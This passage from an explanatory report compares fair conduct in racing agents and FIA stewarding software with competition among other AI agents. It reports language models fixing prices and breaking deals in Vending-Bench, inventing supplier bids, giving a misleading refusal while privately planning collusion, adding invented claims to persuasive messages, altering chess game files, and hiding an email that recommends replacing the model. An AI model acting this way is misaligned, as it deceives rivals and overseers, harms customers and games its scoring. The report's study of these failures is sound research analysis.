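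The version with one reward function had a pass rate of eight out of ten, which makes it roughly as well behaved as GT Sophy by this standard. Each limit was the worst result among five GT Sophy agents, so a sixth agent trained the same way would have a one-in-six chance of exceeding any given limit. With two limits, its chance of exceeding at least one would be between a sixth and a third, so it would pass about 67% to 83% of the time.

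The result for language-model comments is harder to interpret because the model was instructed to summarise the agent's behaviour objectively, without saying whether any of it was good or bad. The person had no such restriction and could presumably write that the agent was bumping other cars and should stop. A model allowed to criticise might have done better.

Ma and colleagues tested the model's preferences separately. Ten people who knew the game watched pairs of agents from ten randomly chosen rounds and picked the better one, without knowing which reward functions had produced them. At least two people judged each pair. The agreement rates were:

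| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One person with the others | 78.54% |
| Model with people, using video and driving data | 74.14% |
| Model with people, using driving data only | 71.48% |
| Model with people, using video only | 62.96% |

Random guessing would give 50% agreement, so the model came close to human agreement when it had both kinds of data. The remaining gap may be larger than it seems. If every pair had a right answer and all the judges made independent mistakes, these agreement rates would mean that people were wrong about 12% of the time and the model about 18% of the time, or about 50% more often.

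The automated judge got most of its ability from the driving data, and adding video improved its performance by less than three percentage points. The human judges had only video. An automated judge of this kind would be much weaker on a real track, where exact data on every car may not exist.

These rates also measure agreement about which agent was better overall, not which was fairer. Many of the pairs were probably easy to judge, because the agents were only partly trained and one may have been much faster. The model also received at most the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever ended sooner, of drives lasting 10 to 30 minutes. That excerpt was a reasonable choice because an agent that starts last probably meets most of its traffic early, but it would miss a shove on the last lap.

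### How far the result reaches

All of these experiments used one car on one track, Lake Maggiore. The track has hairpins, fast corners and a long straight, but not Sarthe's crowded first chicane, where GT Sophy's designers had the most trouble with collisions. The opponents were all built-in cars. In Sony AI's earlier experiment, agents that trained only against such cars were too aggressive against better ones, so agents that pass this test might still be unfit to race people.

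One of the researchers wrote all the human comments. Someone who knows both reinforcement learning and racing may give unusually useful feedback, and another person might be stricter or more lenient about contact. The experiment showed that this researcher's comments helped, but not how much the result would vary between commentators.

The limits define good conduct as being no worse than the roughest of five GT Sophy agents. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this favours GT Sophy when finishing places are compared, because its agents could never be disqualified. The limits also make GT Sophy's habits the standard. If GT Sophy blocks too aggressively without touching anyone, an agent that does the same will pass, while one that makes more harmless contact than GT Sophy will fail. The researchers also kept only the middle half of each agent's 100 races, ranked by performance, which may have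 removed some of the worst incidents.

Newer models have overtaken both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. This matters most for the weak results, because a current model might judge video better or write more useful comments. The 3 out of 10 shows how those models performed with those instructions, not what language models can do now. Better models would not fix the limits of measures such as contact time, which would still not show whether a rival was forced off the road.

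Reading the generated reward functions was also an unreliable substitute for watching the agents. Ma and colleagues compared each function with the one their experts had written for GT Sophy, and the similarity between the two correlated only weakly (−0.177) with where the resulting agent finished. For two unusual goals, racing in reverse and drifting as much as possible, they used no numerical limits and relied on people to decide whether the agents had succeeded.

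### Software that helps human stewards

Formula 1 has automated part of its judging, starting with track limits. The FIA had to review more than 1,000 suspected breaches at the 2023 Austrian Grand Prix, according to Motorsport.com's *How the FIA will use AI to police one of F1's most…* (2026). The FIA says a computer-vision tool that compares a car's outline with reference points at the edge of the track has since cut the number of cases needing human involvement by 95%.

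For 2026 the FIA added the Every Car All Turns (ECAT) system, which also covers corners without a suitable camera. It combines each car's position with its times over short sections of track and compares them with a model of normal driving. A car triggers an alert if it strays unusually far from the racing line or enters a virtual zone drawn on the map. A driver who swerves to avoid a crash could presumably trigger one too. That would be a serious flaw in a reward function, but here it takes only a little of somebody's time, because people still evaluate the strikes and warning flags.

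Those people work partly at a remote operations centre in Biggin Hill, near London, which has been fully operational since August 2026. *FIA Race Operations Centre* (Mitchell, 2026) describes 20 to 30 specialists tracking all 22 cars. When the software flags a possible breach, they check it on camera angles that television viewers don't see. In the centre's early days, one person had to watch each corner for the whole race.

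Software also helps with collisions, mainly by gathering evidence. The Race's *Inside the tech system and AI policing Formula 1* explains that when race control, a team, the remote centre or the stewards report a possible incident, the system automatically puts the relevant video and data in a folder. The stewards then decide who, if anyone, was to blame.

The FIA does not seem to be planning to automate that decision. Its president, Mohammed Ben Sulayem, called removing the human factor entirely "impossible" (Stade, 2026, *FIA-president wil herhaling van controverse rond Masi voorkomen*). The FIA and its drivers agree that guidelines can't cover every scenario, so they want an experienced former driver on each panel of stewards. The panels currently have four members drawn from a larger group. According to Formula 1, the planned department of full-time stewards will have 12 to 15 members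 and is meant to make decisions more consistent.

A more consistent group of stewards could also help anyone training software to judge incidents. Such software would need many examples with reliable verdicts, and GT Sophy's designers gave up on a fault classifier partly because they had too few. Public records from real racing may not supply enough of them. *Predictive Conformal Slip Monitoring* (2026), a study of software that tries to predict when a car will lose grip, searched race-control messages and lap data from the 2023 Formula 1 race at Monza for spins, off-track excursions and other incidents that could be used to check its predictions.

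The records contain 14 incidents, no more than three for any driver, and all are laps deleted for exceeding track limits. A judge trained on them would have no collisions to learn from and could learn only to recognise cars that had left the track, which the FIA's software already does.

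## Competition and rule-breaking in agents outside racing

Agents also compete for road space, customers, votes and wins in games, usually without stewards to judge them. Road driving is the closest of these to racing. Traffic has no winner, but a car that forces its way into a junction gains time by delaying others.

### Self-play on ordinary roads

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained simulated road users through self-play alone, without recordings of human driving. Their simulator, Gigaflow, placed up to 150 agents on a map and gave each a destination. One neural network controlled all of them, from pedestrian-sized agents to large vehicles.

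The reward function encouraged agents to reach the destination, make progress and keep to the lane. It penalised collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, and crossing a stop line at a red light. The researchers gave each agent randomly chosen weights for these terms. Some agents drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. Each agent observed only its own weights, so it had to be ready for any kind of driver.

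The researchers also made up to 10% of the agents brake sharply at random moments and up to 5% occasionally lose sight of other vehicles. This gave the other agents practice with unexpected braking, which GT Sophy had not gotten from plain self-play.

After 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, the policy beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios on one of these benchmarks, Waymax. The researchers, who had an interest in the result, judged that only five were both avoidable and their agent's fault.

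They also report an average of 17.5 years of continuous driving, or more than 3 million km, between incidents. For this test they set every agent's weights to favour safety and reduced the random disturbances in the simulation, so the figure only covers the policy driving among cautious copies of itself. The Zurich drones that had trained together also almost never hit each other, yet they did much worse against unfamiliar opponents. The benchmarks are better evidence of how the policy handles unfamiliar drivers, although fairly simple rules controlled the other cars in them.

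Self-play can therefore produce orderly driving, at least in simulation, if the copies differ enough from each other. The amount of training probably mattered too. In one test, where an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic into one, the agents merged reliably only after about 100 billion steps of experience.

The researchers also limited red lights in training to ten seconds, because discounting reduces the value of rewards that come after a wait. With a discount factor of 0.99 per 0.3-second step, for example, a ten-second wait lowers the present value of arriving by about 28%, and a one-minute wait lowers it by about 87%. At a long light, an agent might therefore gain more by driving through and taking the penalty. The short lights removed that incentive for agents with a heavy red-light penalty, and the trained policy still handled the longer lights in the benchmarks. Sony AI had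 similarly switched off the passing reward at Sarthe in the chicanes that agents could gain by cutting.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a later attempt to build on Gigaflow that trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with the aim of eventually driving there. The policies negotiated intersections without collisions in scenarios the researchers constructed, but fell short of Gigaflow's benchmark results. The researchers' explanations include reward hacking at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs, and too much reliance on other vehicles' cooperation. Self-play produced the same reliance on cooperation in racing.

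Other researchers add human behaviour to self-play training. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play drivers may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people, and rewards its agents for resembling a learned model of human driving. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) also combine self-play with human data in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. This is close to Laidlaw's proposal for preventing reward hacking, which might have made GT Sophy somewhat slower. The drawback is probably smaller on public roads, because other drivers benefit when a car is predictable.

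### Winning over an audience

A false claim in an advertisement may win a sale without any penalty, whereas a collision on the road brings an immediate one. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when language models are trained to win over customers, voters and social media users. They use the title to mean competitive success achieved by sacrificing good conduct.

For each product, political candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. The language model GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people, who each chose the message they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested each on 1,024 new items per task. Another language model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for misconduct.

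El and Zou instructed the models to keep a sales pitch "true to the provided description", a campaign speech faithful to the candidate's biography, and a post faithful to the facts. But these instructions played no part in choosing the winning message. The simulated customers saw the two pitches but not the product description, so they could not check the pitches against it, and training reinforced whichever pitch they preferred.

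With text feedback, the results were:

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Misconduct measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Figures not in the source | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Figures not in the source | 5.70% | 7.23% |
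| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Figures not in the source | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Figures not in the source | 1.66% | 4.79% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. In a post about a bombing, it raised the death toll from 78 to 80.

Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The paper's abstract reports a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, which is about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. The 6.3% increase in sales reported alongside it came from the other training method, and the abstract's election figures combine results from different models. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where the number with invented figures rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. Llama's posts won more often, and fewer of them contained invented figures.

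The checks were also crude. The check for invented figures flagged any number missing from the source, even a correct one, and missed false claims without numbers. Another check flagged populist phrases, although the instructions had not forbidden them and about a quarter of the speeches already contained them before training. People validated each check on only ten clean and ten offending examples, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of one or two per cent, which is as high as some of the rates in the table.

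El and Zou also tested persuasion on real people. In 925 choices between product descriptions, people preferred the trained Llama model's descriptions 56.2% of the time, almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. This confirms that the model had become more persuasive, but it doesn't show that false claims were the reason.

When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by traits such as age and income instead of short biographies, the models again won more often. Misrepresentation rose by an average of 18% and populism by 19%. But invented figures in speeches did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%, so winning did not always require more misconduct. They report no comparison model trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the increase may come from the extra training and not from competition.

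The sales results resemble GT Sophy's learning to hit rivals in ways that its fault rules excused, but the training for the sales task contained no penalty at all. The obvious remedy is to discard false messages before the audience votes. El and Zou suggest using automatic checks during training to suppress misconduct, but warn that no single check would catch every kind.

### Rival vending machines

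Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, tests how language models run a business over a long period. In its Vending-Bench 2 simulation, each model gets $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine. The model chooses stock, negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, pay and trade with each other.

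Andon Labs instructs the models to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance at the end of the year. Only the final balance is scored, so lying or fixing prices lowers a model's score only if it loses the model money. Price-fixing is illegal in the real world, but here it is not penalised in itself, much as a racing game may not penalise an agent for bouncing off walls.

In a July 2026 round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol competed against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The models knew their rivals were AI systems but not which ones, because they all had human pseudonyms. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of how the first price agreement failed. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

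A seller makes 65 cents a bottle at $2.15 and 64 cents at $2.14. If three sellers all charge $2.15 and share 300 customers equally, each earns $65. If one of them cuts its price by a cent and every customer goes to the cheapest machine, that seller earns $192 and the other two earn nothing.

According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. These counts are a poor measure of fairness because breaking a price-fixing agreement deceives a rival but also lowers prices for customers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) instead puts Opus 5 first, with an average of $11,182. That figure appears to come from the single-player test, for which TechFeed reports the same average over five runs.

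The models could report each other to the management, but such reports do little unless someone acts on them. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) says that no overseer intervened, and that Opus 5 also invented supplier bids and ignored refunds.

Models with the same goal behaved very differently. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel in the Arena. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so it could dictate the competitor's prices. GPT-5.5 was "basically clean" and won its Arena round by charging less, according to an interview with Andon Labs' co-founder in Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*.

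In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then pursued it as "market stabilization". The model also refused one invitation to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices, so its refusal would have misled anyone who read only its messages.

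Opus 4.8 may have earned less money because it behaved better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it formed fewer cartels than earlier models and performed worse. But it also did worse in the single-player test, where there are no rivals to collude with, so forming fewer cartels can't fully explain its weaker results. GPT-5.5's victory is further evidence that a model can win without fixing prices.

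Collusion also appears in auctions. The forum post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes language models that bid against each other over eight rounds and could exchange messages. All the models tested formed cartels and agreed on prices without any suggestion that they should. The racing agent GT Sophy could not collude this way because it could not negotiate with its opponents.

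### Breaking the rules when a fair win is out of reach

GT Sophy could only steer, accelerate and brake, so it could not tamper with the recorded result of a race. Language models that operate a computer have more options. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation that studies AI risks, asked language models to beat a much stronger chess program. The models had access to the files that stored the game, and some altered the position instead of playing on.

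The opponent in this study was so strong that the models had little prospect of a fair win in any game. People often cite the study as evidence that models cheat when they are losing, but to test whether losing made the difference, researchers would also need to give the same models the same file access against weak opponents.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes the chess experiment and a similar one with tic-tac-toe as toy settings. It instead tests models in eight other situations where an unintended action would score well. In one, a model records sales on the last day of the quarter but has too few valid ones to meet its quota. Its emails contain opportunities to cheat, such as logging a colleague's sale or one with too large a discount. This setting had one of the highest average rates of misconduct.

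In another setting, a model sorting a user's emails faces something like a rival, because one email recommends replacing the model with a better email assistant. The researchers measured how much more often the model hid this email than a similar one recommending a new assistant for the messaging service Slack.

Every leading model tested exploited its instructions at least sometimes in most of the eight settings. Forbidding particular exploits substantially reduced the rate but did not eliminate misconduct. Letting a model give up on an impossible task did not eliminate it either. In four pairs of open models, the version with further reinforcement learning for reasoning exploited its instructions 32% to 170% more often than the version without it. The increase was largest in coding tasks, which were also part of the models' training. Most of these tasks had no opponent, so this kind of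 rule-breaking does not require competition.

In the Zurich drone races, the human pilot seemed to take more risks when behind, while the trained drones kept the same margins. The scoring could explain the difference, since the drones' reward gave them almost no reason to take risks to gain a place, whereas the human pilot had little to lose when behind in a two-drone race. Similarly, a model that must beat a far stronger chess program, or meet a quota that honest sales can't reach, will fail if it follows the rules. If getting caught scores no worse than failing honestly, the model loses nothing by cheating.

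### What racing provides and other competition often lacks

Racing takes place on a fixed course, so Sony AI could tune GT Sophy's reward weights for each track and stage the few situations that decide races there. Gigaflow's designers had to prepare agents for unfamiliar roads, so they stretched, flipped and otherwise altered eight maps to make 128. A year of business negotiations has no course or map to work from, and a designer can't list in advance every kind of agreement two sellers might reach.

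Many racing offences can also be detected immediately. Gran Turismo gave GT Sophy's designers a contact flag ten times a second, which was imperfect but early enough to influence training. By contrast, a customer who buys the supposedly silicone watch case finds out what it is made of only after delivery, and a cartel's customers may never learn that they paid too much. A regulator's fine might come years later, and by then the company may have trained several newer models on the same sales data.

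Simulation is cheap when it mainly has to represent vehicles. Gigaflow's 1.6 billion km of training cost less than about $8,000, or under $5 per million km. People are harder to simulate. When El and Zou described the audience differently, different kinds of misconduct increased. Long business simulations are also expensive to repeat. A single run of Vending-Bench 2 takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and a few runs can easily miss rare but serious misconduct.

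Competitors accept the authority of race officials, and a driver forced off the track has every reason to complain to them. Cartel members have no such reason, because they harm people outside the contest. In the chess study, the models could alter the record that decided the result. Some companies do restrict what others may train the models they provide to do. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini for the election task, OpenAI's service rejected the job as unsafe, but it accepted the sales and social media tasks. The service checked the subject of the training but did not check whether the resulting messages were true.

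Racing drivers also share rules that protect them from each other. Huang and colleagues' attacker gained from the one-motion rule only when it counted on the defender to obey, so it mattered that both cars planned with the same rule. The vending models' price floor was a rule shared by rivals too, but it protected the sellers at their customers' expense. Most drivers on public roads know the same rules, but a child who runs into the street may not, so a policy that relies on everyone else's cooperation would be dangerous there.
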